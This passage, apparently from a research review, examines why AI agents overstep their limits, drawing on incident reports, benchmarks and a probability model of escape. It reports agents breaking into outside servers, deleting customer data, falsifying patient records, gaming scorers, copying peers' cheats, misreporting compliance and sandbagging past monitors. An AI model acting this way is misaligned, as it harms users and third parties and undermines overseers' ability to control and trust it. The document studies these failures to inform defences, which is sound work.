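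Bouke's rule also favours tests over everyday use. AISI and Anthropic had full records of their agents' actions and staff to search them. When an agent deletes a customer's data, the most detailed account often comes from the customer, as it did from Crane at PocketOS. That account would not have been enough under Bouke's rule, and the PocketOS deletion is not among the 22 incidents. Wang and colleagues found far more cases in deployment, partly because they accepted press reports and used a looser definition.

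## Why do agents go on past their limits?

In 13 of the 22 incidents that Bouke reviewed, the developer or evaluator reported that the agent carried on instead of stopping or asking a human. Researchers have proposed several causes: tasks that nobody could finish within the rules, limits that drop out of the agent's record, having no way to stop, pressure to persist, and the example of other agents. Most well-documented incidents involve more than one of these, so the best evidence comes from experiments that change one cause at a time.

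### Tasks that cannot be finished

An agent that can finish its task within the rules has little reason to break them. If the task is impossible, the agent can stop, use up its time or try something outside its scope. Impossible tasks mostly arise by accident, for example because a file is missing or a test target has expired. Bouke classes the task as impossible within the agent's scope in six of the 22 incidents and as possible in three. In nine, the published reports don't settle the question. A second, independent reading of the same reports matched his classification only 55% of the time, usually because one reading included an inferred answer where the other had none.

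The best numbers come from ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face intrusion. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks (22%), but OpenAI reported that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. Bouke uses these figures to calculate how much more likely agents were to discuss a never-solved task.

Suppose the agents discussed 100 different tasks. Then 93 came from the 198 never-solved tasks and 7 from the other 700. That is 47% of the never-solved tasks and 1% of the rest:

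(93 / 198) ÷ (7 / 700) ≈ 0.47 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 47

The choice of 100 doesn't affect the ratio, because doubling it doubles both shares. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board. This assumes that both of OpenAI's percentages refer to the same 898 tasks. OpenAI rounded the 93%, so the exact ratio could be from about 44 to 51.

The ratio counts tasks, so a task that one agent mentioned once counts as much as a task that a hundred agents argued about. It does not show that an agent with an impossible task was 47 times as likely to overstep. An agent with an impossible task also has longer to find the board, because it keeps running while an agent that solves its task stops. If solvable tasks took one hour and impossible ones ran for 20, a small and equal chance per hour of finding the board would alone produce a ratio of nearly 20. These hours are hypothetical,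 as OpenAI has not published the real ones. Some of the 198 tasks may also be very hard rather than impossible.

Even so, it would take a large distortion to produce a ratio of 47 if there were no real difference. But an impossible task was clearly not enough to make an agent use the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so if it ran each task about equally often, more than 4,000 of them had a task that was never solved, yet only about 1,200 used the board.

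### Limits that drop out of the record

A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so when the record of a task grows too long, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary. The summary has to keep the goal and the progress so far, or the agent can't continue. A sentence about what the agent must not do is easier to lose, because the summary still makes sense without it.

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such a sentence disappears. They gave five models ordinary tasks, such as sorting email or recovering a cloud service, in a simulated environment. Every task could be completed in a permitted way. They varied whether the agent's record still contained its limits, whether a forbidden action was available, and whether the prompt made the task urgent. They counted a loss of control only if the forbidden action took effect.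 Each figure in the table covers 300 runs, half of them urgent.

| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Limits still in the record | 0% | 9.33% |
| Limits left out of the summary | 0% | 55% |

The two zeros follow from the design, since an agent cannot complete an action that the environment does not offer. The main finding is the rise from 9.33% to 55%. Urgency had a much smaller effect. When the limits were missing and the forbidden action was available, an urgent prompt raised the rate from 49.3% to 60.7%, though one of the five models did slightly better with the urgent prompt.

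The researchers then tested agents on ten new kinds of work. Every run had an urgent prompt, left out the limits and gave the agent a chance to take a forbidden action. Agents lost control in 62% of 250 runs. When Ying and colleagues restored only the limits, the figure fell to 0%. In one task, the agent was supposed to prepare to roll a production service back to an older version, then wait for the release owner's approval. When the summary included the goal but not the approval requirement, every agent carried out the rollback itself.

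In four of the ten kinds of work, agents whose summary kept the limits never lost control, while 87% of those whose summary omitted them did. The researchers picked those four because they produced many failures, so 87% is not typical. They also removed the limits on purpose, so the experiment shows how much damage a bad summary can do but doesn't measure how often scaffolds write one.

Agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote, while carrying it out, that it was out of bounds, so forgetting can't explain why they went on. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing in a controlled setting. It used 97 office tasks in seven fictional organisations, and in each one the agent could fully reach the goal only by breaking a rule. In one version the rule was in an internal document that the task pointed to, and in another the user stated it in the request. Twelve models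 with downloadable weights broke the rule in 32.2% of runs when it was in the document and in 4.7% when the user stated it.

The agents had usually seen the rules they broke. In a variant of the test that pushed them to persist, the rule had appeared on their screen before they first used a work tool in 98.3% of the violations of document rules. The researchers used another model to examine 98 violations, and in 87 of them the agent had written the rule down.

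This seems to conflict with the 0% that Ying and colleagues found once the limits were restored. One likely reason is that their agents could obey the limits and still finish the job, whereas the agents in *Unfinished-Bench* could not. A visible limit may work much less well when obeying it prevents the agent from reaching its goal. The two teams used mostly different models, though, so this comparison is tentative.

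### No way to stop

Many agents get tasks with no accepted way to give up. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured the effect of offering one. The benchmark's tests contradict the written tasks, so a model can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks in a version based on real software projects.

The researchers then told the models that if they found an error in the task, they could submit a phrase asking for human intervention, which would end the run immediately. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9%. The rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

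The instructions already told the models to stop and explain if the tests were flawed. On a simpler set of problems, this strict wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate to 1%, from 92% under a loose prompt. On the software projects it only cut the rate from 66% to 54%, so most of the improvement there came from the exit. Bouke points out two possible explanations. The exit may have given the model an alternative when it was about to cheat, or its presence may have made the model less inclined to cheat at all.

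These 2025 models cheated inside a test and did not reach other people's systems. But a working exit had a similar effect in Anthropic's replays of the research model that had broken into a real company. Incident reports rarely mention whether the agent had such an option. Bouke found only one report that did, about the early Claude Opus 4.6 whose abort command was broken.

An exit also helps only if the agent decides to use it. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes agents that searched a failing source of information. They correctly judged its results useless, but rarely stopped searching and answered, even after five such judgements. When the researchers stated a search budget, agents tended to stop when it ran out. No rule prevented the agents from stopping earlier, and they had nothing to gain from another search, so an agent can keep going simply because it is bad at turning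 a judgement into a decision to stop.

### Persistence and reasoning effort

Developers want agents that don't give up at the first error message, and prompts often include instructions to continue until the task is done. Lee and colleagues ran their office tasks with and without this pressure. In the persistent version, they prompted the agent to see the task through and, whenever it stopped early, automatically sent a message telling it to keep going, up to six times. The violation rate rose from 32.2% to 43.6% for rules in documents and from 4.7% to 8.5% for rules the user had stated.

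One agent had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures and had only one. It tried to sign as an authorised person, but the payment tool rejected the attempt, so the agent stopped and reported that the payment was waiting for a signature. After the second automatic message, it noted that an exception in the procedure was meant for payments returned by the bank, used the exception anyway, and reported that it had followed the documentation. When the user stated the signature rule directly, the same model followed it through all six messages.

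The messages account for at most half of the extra violations, because in the other half the agent broke the rule before the first message arrived. Persistent agents also made more tool calls, 41 in a typical run compared with 22, so some of the increase in violations may come from having more chances to break the rule.

OpenAI saw a related pattern in the Hugging Face incident. Agents were more likely to use the message board when they ran at higher reasoning effort, a developer setting that controls how much text a model produces while working through a problem. OpenAI published this as a chart without numbers, but Bouke reads the rate as roughly zero at the three lowest of seven settings, rising to about 7% at the highest.

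In a controlled study, agents were no more likely to use a forbidden tool at high reasoning effort than at low. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Test-time reasoning effort and unauthorized tool use in language-model agents*, ran two versions of GPT-5.6 through 14 simulated clerical jobs, such as procurement and sorting bug reports, at the lowest and highest public effort settings. The goal was 100% completion, but an honest agent could reach only 80% to 90%. A forbidden tool could close the gap in two thirds of the runs, but no agent called it in any of the 840 runs.

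Chance can't account for the difference between the two results. If we treat all 420 high-effort runs as alike, zero violations means the true rate is very probably below about 0.7%, a tenth of the rate Bouke reads from OpenAI's chart. The agents in the clerical study could have broken the rule, because the forbidden tool worked. Bouke misreads the study when he suggests that the software blocked the tool, and the researchers would have recorded a blocked attempt anyway.

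The situations themselves offer a better explanation:

- The clerical agents had a proper procedure for items they could not complete, and following it counted as success. An agent with an unsolvable ExploitGym task believed that it had to produce the flag or fail.
- Xu and Wu put the ban in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before its task. In *Unfinished-Bench*, too, agents mostly obeyed rules that arrived as instructions.
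- "High effort" meant very different amounts of work. In the clerical study, the median run at the highest setting used fewer than 500 tokens (words or word fragments) of reasoning. OpenAI gave some of its agents far more than its public products allow.
- The clerical agents worked alone, so none of them could find a message board full of other agents' ideas for cheating.

On this view, more effort gives a stuck agent more time to find a way around the rules, but doesn't itself make the agent break them. The clerical study offers some support. At high effort, the agents much more often looked up how their results would be counted. In the condition where the forbidden tool had no effect, the share of runs with such a lookup rose from 39% to 79% for one version of GPT-5.6 and reached 100% for the other. The agents then did nothing improper with what they learned. But on software tasks with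 an available shortcut, *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol read the stored reference fix, in effect the answer, on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at very high effort.

Whether higher effort increases or reduces unauthorised actions may also depend on the model. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), higher effort reduced them for GPT-5.6 Sol and increased them for Claude Sonnet 5 in all three scaffolds tested. None of the study's 12 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the differences could be due to chance.

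### Other agents

One of the agents in the Hugging Face attack gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how strong that influence is in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that it could pass only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record showed only honest work.

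Rejecting cheats only partly deterred agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid considers whether agents take an accepted cheat as permission, or whether a stuck agent simply finds code that works in the record. Both probably contribute. Agents copied the same cheat more often when it was labeled "accepted", which suggests that permission matters, but they also copied many rejected cheats, which suggests that a working method was useful in itself.

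Agents working alone also cheated more often when one added sentence gave them permission. With an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Three rounds after the first cheat, 30% were cheating, or 12% if honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. Warnings worked less well once a cheat had been accepted. In teams, 82% of agents still cheated after a single warning.

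Every task was a programming problem with one bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not pick up the cheating and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

### Poor security or learned goals?

Some developers and evaluators blame these incidents mainly on poor security and instructions. They say operators left networks open and keys unsecured, wrote vague rules and set impossible tasks. Google and the testing company Irregular have both argued along these lines, as Anthropic did before withdrawing its judgement. Considerable evidence supports this view. In 19 of the 22 incidents that Bouke reviewed, a supposedly isolated environment had an open route to the internet. Small changes in wording also had large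 effects in the experiments by Zhong and Vaid, and OpenAI's public prompt and software cut attacks in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

But an open route explains only why an attempt succeeded, not why the agent made it, and the two questions need separate measurements. Security also can't explain why models behave so differently in the same environment. In the persistent version of *Unfinished-Bench*, GLM 5.3 broke rules stated in documents in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. The rules, tools and permissions were identical, so the difference must come from the models. But a low rate isn't always a good sign. The smaller gpt-oss-20b sometimes avoided violations because it hardly did any work.

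The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI stresses a different cause in its September brief, which explains how training can produce goals that nobody assigned, along with behaviour such as reward hacking and reward tampering (interfering with the scoring process itself). During training, a model attempts many tasks, and whatever it did in high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. If a passing result scores well however the model got it, the model can learn to aim for the passing result itself.

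OpenAI reviewed the training of the models in the Hugging Face incident and found that agents had been rewarded for going past their limits. In one task, an agent had to recreate a hidden software library by comparing outputs. It found a way to read the hidden program, copied it and received a good score. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice website that offered no way to set the time. It gained administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and was rewarded. An agent that reported either task as blocked would presumably have scored nothing.

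Attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during one training run. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. This is the most direct evidence for the panel's explanation, because the behaviour grew during training. The evidence is limited, however, because OpenAI searched its own records knowing what it was looking for, and these charts cover training runs behind a single research model. The company also notes that users often want an agent to find a shortcut, which makes it hard to decide what training should punish.

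Vague instructions also don't easily explain why the agents tried to fool the scorer, because an agent that believed its method was allowed would have had no reason to hide it. The agents' goals are less clear. Most of their behaviour is consistent with trying to get a passing score, but some agents ran experiments for the group that could ruin their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues offer the partial explanation that some of these agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. Nothing in the published record shows that the agents had a goal that lasted beyond the evaluation.

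Both explanations seem necessary for the Hugging Face case. Training made the agents more likely to look for a way out, and weak security let them find one. How much each contributed is an open question, but several kinds of evidence could help answer it.

Developers save copies of a model during training and could run them in the same environment with the same instructions. If attempts to exceed limits rose after a particular stage of training, that would point to the training in that stage. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to examine whether specific training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. In the Hugging Face case, outside investigators could not run the main model.

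To test whether poor instructions led an agent to overstep, researchers can restart the same model from shortly before that point, with an explicit limit and a working way to exit the task. Poor instructions were probably a large part of the cause if the agent then stops, but not if it reads the limit and carries on.

OpenAI's hundredfold improvement may have occurred because the public prompt made the limits clear, or because the model learned to behave well only in settings that look like a finished product. Testing the same rules in prompts that resemble neither the product nor the training tasks would help tell these explanations apart.

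If an agent knows that its result will not be scored and still breaks into other systems, a learned habit of chasing scores is not enough to explain its behavior.

### When a mistake is the better explanation

Some incidents can be explained without a learned goal. When Replit's agent deleted a customer's database, nobody was scoring it, and the deletion did not bring its work closer to completion. If the agent was reacting to empty query results, as reported, it most likely misread the situation.

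The Claude Opus 4.6 case also began with an error, when the agent accidentally made its own task impossible. But the agent correctly identified the problem, and its later attack on a stranger's machine was a separate failure that a mistake doesn't explain.

After Mythos 5 published a malicious package, researchers replayed the case with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model still acted outside the sandbox about as often as before, which is evidence against incompetence as the explanation. The same kind of replay could settle the PocketOS case.

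## How likely is an agent to overstep, and does that fall as models improve?

An agent that rarely oversteps at any one moment may still be likely to do so over a long task, because it gets many chances. Bouke describes this with a simple probability model. He divides a run into attempts, which could be single commands or complete tries at the task, and gives the agent a budget, the largest number of attempts it can make. At each attempt, one of four things happens:

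- the agent finishes the task within its scope;
- it makes a safe stop, by ending the task or asking a human;
- it escapes its scope, meaning that an action outside the scope takes effect;
- it continues to the next attempt.

The run ends when the agent finishes, stops or escapes. If the agent tries something outside its scope and the environment blocks it, the attempt counts as continuing, since the agent can try again.

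### The chance of escape within a budget

If the chances are the same at every attempt, the chance that the agent escapes before its budget runs out is

F = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

K is the number of attempts the budget allows. At each attempt, s is the chance of finishing, g is the chance of a safe stop, and e is the chance of escaping. Their sum, h, is the chance that the run ends at that attempt. The part in square brackets is the chance that the run ends within K attempts, and e / h is the share of those endings that are escapes.

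Suppose an agent has ten attempts, never stops safely, and has a 1% chance of finishing and a 1% chance of escaping at each attempt. The chance that its run ends within ten attempts is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18.3%. Half of those endings are escapes, so F is 9.1% (Bouke prints 9.2%). If both chances are 10%, the run has an 89.3% chance of ending within ten attempts, and F is 44.6%.

Each agent is as likely to escape as to finish, so with unlimited attempts each would escape half the time. But a test that allows only ten attempts would make the slower agent look about five times safer.

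An operator can also use the formula to decide how many attempts to allow. To keep the chance of escape at 5% or below, the operator could allow five attempts if both chances are 1%, but none if both are 10%.

A real agent's chance of escaping is unlikely to stay the same from one attempt to the next. An agent may try the permitted routes first and look for others only when those fail, so its chance of escaping would rise during the run. It may also behave differently if it knows it has only two attempts left. Researchers therefore can't use a result from ten attempts to predict what happens over a hundred unless they also know how the chance changes.

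### What a safe stop changes

If a task is impossible within the rules, s is zero. An agent that never stops trying will then eventually escape, however small its chance at each attempt. The table shows the chance of escape on such a task when e is 1%.

| Chance of a safe stop at each attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 100% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 43.4% | 50% |
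| 9% | 6.5% | 10.0% | 10% |

Stopping makes little difference over ten attempts but a large one over a hundred, so it matters most for agents that run for a long time. A stop counts toward g only if it works, so the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 with the broken abort command had a g of zero, however often it tried to stop.

In the formula, a monitor that shuts down the run has the same effect as a safe stop, but one that only records what happens doesn't change the chance of escape.

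### Many agents at once

If N agents work independently and each has a chance F of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − (1 − F)^N. When F is 9.1%, that chance is 61.7% for ten agents and more than 99.9% for a hundred.

Copies of one model on the same task are unlikely to behave independently, because they share its tendencies. The chance that at least one of ten agents escapes could therefore be anywhere from 9.1%, if they all escape in the same circumstances, to 91%, if no two ever do. For copies of a model, it is probably towards the lower end, but an escape by one would then often mean an escape by several.

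Agents that exchange messages are even harder to model. Bouke considers treating a group that shares its findings as a single agent that makes all the group's attempts, but regards this as a hypothesis to test because messages can change the chances for each attempt. In Vaid's experiments, for example, a calculation based on how agents behaved alone would have badly underestimated how often they cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

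### Attempt rate and boundary yield

The chance of escape at each attempt is itself a product:

e = a × b

The attempt rate, a, is the chance that the agent tries something outside its scope. The boundary yield, b, is the chance that the surrounding system lets such a try succeed. An agent that tries something outside its scope 20% of the time, behind a boundary that blocks 95% of those tries, has a 1% chance of escaping. An agent that tries 1% of the time with no boundary has the same chance. But if the first agent's boundary failed, its chance of escaping would rise to 20%.

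Researchers can measure attempts separately from harm by using a test environment that blocks and logs every forbidden action. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, used this approach in a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a rule against splitting payments to get around it. The software blocked forbidden transfers in one condition and allowed them in another. On requests that required some arithmetic, the model Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs when the software blocked them, and completed one in 41% of runs when the software allowed them.

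The design is useful, but dividing 41 by 82 doesn't establish what share of attempts the boundary let through. Bouke treats the two figures as coming from the same runs, but they come from separate conditions, and in the second the software was not supposed to block anything. The paper also gives 50 runs per condition in one place and 100 for this comparison in another. Since 41 runs are 82% of 50 and 41% of 100, the gap might even come from using different totals.

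Llama 3.1 never recommended breaking the rules when it could only answer in text, but its violation rate reached 85% on ambiguously worded requests when it had a transfer tool. Testing it only as a chatbot would have missed these violations.

Bouke also cites an experiment by Ivanov that recorded both factors in the same runs. One model attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs (an attempt rate of 92%) and succeeded in 3 of those 23 (a boundary yield of 13%).

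The attempt rate depends on the task as well as the model. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on 89 programming tasks under security controls like those many companies use, such as a list of permitted websites and read-only system folders. A third of the runs with complete logs (675 of 2,051) hit at least one block. The share was 14.4% on tasks whose standard solution still worked, 51.6% on those that needed a different solution and 67.8% on those the controls had made impossible to complete properly.

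The agents hadn't been told about the controls, so these blocks don't measure disobedience, but they do show that a block rarely made an agent give up. On the tasks that remained solvable, the share of runs that failed after stopping unusually early was 2.4% without the controls and 2.7% with them, while the share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%. Continuing was often the right choice on those tasks because a permitted workaround existed, but it is risky when the only workaround is outside the agent's scope.

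### Do newer models overstep less?

Better skills can raise or lower the chance of escape. A model that finishes more tasks within the rules has a higher s. In the ten-attempt example, raising s from 1% to 20% lowers the chance of escape from 9.1% to 4.3%. But the same skills may help the agent get past a boundary, which raises e. If e doubles to 2% while s stays at 20%, the chance of escape rises to 8.3%. On an impossible task, skills can't raise s, and doubling e raises the chance of escape from 9.6% to 18.3%.

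Only tests can show which effect is larger. The fairest comparison across model generations is in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025), whose current version includes models from 2026. The researchers ran older and newer models from nine product families through the same 40 simulated work scenarios, each with a target that conflicted with an ethical, legal or safety rule.

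In one scenario, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. MiniMax M2.7 decided without evidence that the other 25 patients' lab results were data entry errors and overwrote them. The table shows how often each model deliberately broke the rules.

| Family | Versions | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% |
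| GPT | 5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| Qwen (small) | 3-30B to 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 to 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM | 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% |
| MiniMax M | 2 to 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen (large) | 3-Max to 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% |

The rate rose in four model families and fell in five, but only the increases for Grok and GPT are too large to attribute to chance. The average severity of the agents' conduct clearly fell for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini. AI judges scored all the runs and no human checked their scores, though in 96.5% of cases at least three of the four judges agreed on whether the run broke the rules.

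Small changes in a scenario can matter more than a new model version. Agents broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when they analysed experimental data for a journal submission, but in 4.5% when they did nearly the same analysis for a grant renewal. A benchmark with a few more scenarios of one kind could therefore give the same models quite different scores.

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also found changes in both directions. Its benchmark places coding agents in simulated software projects. Many of the 716 tasks involve planted instructions or warnings in the project files, but 186 offer a safe way and a risky way to do a legitimate job, such as updating part of a database or resetting all of it. On these 186 tasks, the rate of harmful actions fell from 73.1% for GLM-4.7 to 66.3% for GLM-5 but rose from 63.9% for DeepSeek-V3 to 74.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6,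 had a rate of 60.2%. Some of these harmful actions would be bad choices within the agent's scope rather than oversteps.

The figures leave out runs in which a model made no progress or refused needlessly. Across the whole benchmark, these made up 26.1% of runs for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. When they are included, the share of runs with a harmful action rose from about 54% to 69%, so the newer model was both more capable and more likely to do harm on a given task. But misunderstanding the task was the most common cause of harm across all models, at 47.7% of harmful runs, and better models could plausibly make that mistake less often.

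*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured ability and obedience separately, so that weak models would not look safe just because they were unable to overstep. It gave eight models 30 security tasks in which an agent had to retrieve a hidden string of text, which required a particular action. Some runs allowed that action, to measure ability. In others the instructions prohibited it, so the agent could succeed only by overstepping.

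More capable models don't necessarily overstep more. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 81.1% of the unrestricted runs and overstepped in an estimated 30.0% of the restricted ones, while the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 71.1% and overstepped in 65.6%. Trinity Large Thinking had the lowest overstepping rate, 13.3%, but it solved only 12.2% of the unrestricted runs, so it may often have failed to get close enough to the boundary to cross it.

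The estimates combine 227 violations confirmed by the hidden text with 331 found by an AI judge that read the full record of each run. A human expert's check found that the judge missed no violations but wrongly flagged some permitted runs, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower. In 46 of the 331 cases, the agent obtained the text by a forbidden action but never submitted it, so a test that looked only at final answers would have missed these violations.

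Results from different benchmarks can't be combined into a trend, because the tasks differ as well as the models. Claude Opus 4.6 took harmful actions in 60.2% of the no-attacker runs in Hu and colleagues' benchmark, Opus 4.7 broke no rules in Li and colleagues' benchmark, and Opus 4.8 overstepped in 30.0% of the restricted runs in Caldwell and colleagues' benchmark. These results don't show that the problem disappeared with Opus 4.7 and came back with Opus 4.8.

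### What developers report about their newest models

None of these benchmarks includes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In the model's system card, a document describing its tests and safeguards, OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or getting around controls. OpenAI also built a test of difficult or impossible tasks based on the Hugging Face incident. According to Fast Company Middle East, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48.2% of cases, while Astra did so in none.

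That is a large improvement on the kind of task that caused the best-documented incident. However, OpenAI designed the test after the incident, knowing which behaviour to correct, so the zero may not carry over to less familiar situations. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra still took out-of-scope actions in a minority of cases, even when the task stated its scope explicitly. These included simulated attacks on software suppliers.

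Results for Anthropic's models are similarly mixed. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18–25% of cases, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6, in tests of Anthropic's coding agent that started from a prewritten transcript. But Anthropic rates the behaviour of the next model, Mythos 5, as slightly worse than that of Mythos Preview and about level with Opus 4.8, and acknowledges that Mythos 5 still sometimes acts recklessly or destructively.

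Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. The *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. Both are overall judgements, and neither can be converted into a chance of overstepping on a particular task.

Developers can evidently make models overstep less, but models don't automatically overstep less as they become more capable. Even a real fall in the rate of overstepping on tests is hard to interpret if newer models are better at recognising tests. A model that suspects a test might behave more carefully than in ordinary use, or it might treat the exercise as a game and overstep more. Caldwell and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks look like a hacking competition and that they can't tell which way this affects the results.

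In adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately perform badly without being caught, even by monitors built to detect this, according to Futurum Group. It also writes shorter reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, so researchers have less evidence for checking why it behaved well.

### What the published data leave out

Estimating how often agents overstep in ordinary use requires knowing how often ordinary tasks resemble the tests. Every restricted task in the benchmark by Caldwell and colleagues was a dead end, with no permitted way to finish it, so they treat their rates as an upper limit for work where a permitted route exists. Suppose an agent oversteps in 30% of dead-end tasks and never in others. It would overstep in 0.03% of all tasks if one in 1,000 were a dead end, and in 1.5% if one in 20 were. Both shares of dead-end tasks are invented, because nobody appears to have published the real one.

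Benchmarks also rarely record what the formula requires. Bouke reviewed 102 agent evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026. The table shows how many recorded each item at least in part.

| Item | Evaluations, out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Safe stops as a full outcome of their own | 26 |
| Both safe stops and violations as full outcomes | 20 |
| Blocked attempts separately from successful ones | 23 |
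| Running out of budget separately from failure | 20 |
| Whether the agent knew its budget | 10 |
| Step-by-step records released to the public | 26 |

Counting agents that ran out of budget as ordinary failures hides how many were still working when the test ended and might have escaped on their next attempt. The evaluations also used 17 different units for an attempt, from a single tool call to a minute of running time, so a 1% chance of escape per attempt in one can't be compared with a 1% chance in another.

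No evaluation recorded everything needed. Xu and Wu's study of clerical agents came closest. It separated attempts from effects but did not record safe stops as an outcome. Some counts depend on how one interprets unclear papers. The most generous interpretation raises the number of evaluations that recorded safe stops from 26 to 44, but even then, no evaluation with step-by-step records met all the conditions.

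Incident reports have larger gaps. They often leave it unclear whether the task was possible within the rules, and five of the 22 that Bouke reviewed lack information on whether the agent stopped or carried on. The reports also omit how many forbidden actions the agent tried before one succeeded and how many the boundary blocked. A report that describes only a successful break-in at a company would look the same whether the agent succeeded on its first try or after 500 blocked tries. In the first case, the agent's attempt rate may be high, or it may have done something very unusual. In the second, the boundary had mostly worked until then.

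Public databases can't fill these gaps. Wang and colleagues compared 20 records in one database with 16 in another, all with "agent" in the title, and found only six incidents that appeared in both. The reports behind the records rarely document consistently whether an agent needed approval for its actions, whether it ran in the background, or how much it was allowed to do. Without those details, researchers can't compare how the same model behaves under tighter and looser controls.

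Developers have much better records, but publish little from them. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic's automated monitoring found Mythos Preview getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. That is closer to a usable rate than any count of incidents, but a long task can involve hundreds of outputs. If a task takes 300 outputs and each carries an independent 0.01% chance, about 3% of such tasks would include at least one case. The true figure could be far lower, because 0.01% is only an upper limit, or higher if the monitoring missed cases.

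## Why would more capable agents with more access do more damage?

Total damage depends on how often agents overstep and how much harm each incident does. If incidents get worse faster than they get rarer, total damage rises even though the models behave better. In April 2026, Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model it had released on essentially every measure it had, but probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountaineering guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in more danger because people hire her for harder climbs and she can take them to more dangerous places.

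The full argument has five premises:

1. With the same permissions, a more skilled agent can reach more, because it finds routes that nobody meant to leave open.
2. Operators give more useful agents more access and let them work longer without supervision.
3. More capable agents act faster and in greater numbers, and they can pool what they find.
4. Their actions are harder to notice and to undo.
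5. The rate of overstepping does not fall fast enough to offset all this.

In the damage formula, premises 1 and 2 imply a greater reach R. Premise 3 implies more agents n and a higher speed v. Premise 4 implies a longer time t until someone stops them and a smaller recoverable share r. Premise 5 is about how often damage occurs.

Damage grows through capability when a better model does more harm with the same permissions, tools and supervision. It grows through access when operators give a model broader permissions, more tools or longer unsupervised runs. Access can change the risk even if the model stays the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that one copy of a model may run in an isolated test while an identical copy uses tools and contributes to important decisions. Stix and colleagues similarly distinguish a system's own capabilities and tendencies from the setting,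 tools and permissions that people give it. They base their advice on the latter because researchers still understand the model's own contribution poorly.

### Premise 1: more reach from the same permissions

Cyber ranges provide a fairly direct test, because successive models start with the same access to the same simulated network. One of Anthropic's outside partners tested an early version of Mythos Preview on ranges with common real-world weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords. The model completed an attack on a simulated corporate network, which no earlier frontier model had done and which would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more. The testers wanted the model to attack, so the result shows how far a skilled agent can get but not whether it would attack on its own.

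The Hugging Face intrusion, which nobody asked for, allows a comparison of OpenAI's two models. Agents running each model started in the same kind of sandbox, with access to the same package service. According to OpenAI, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran code on one of Hugging Face's servers and got some information about it, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for more. Agents running the internal research model gained administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

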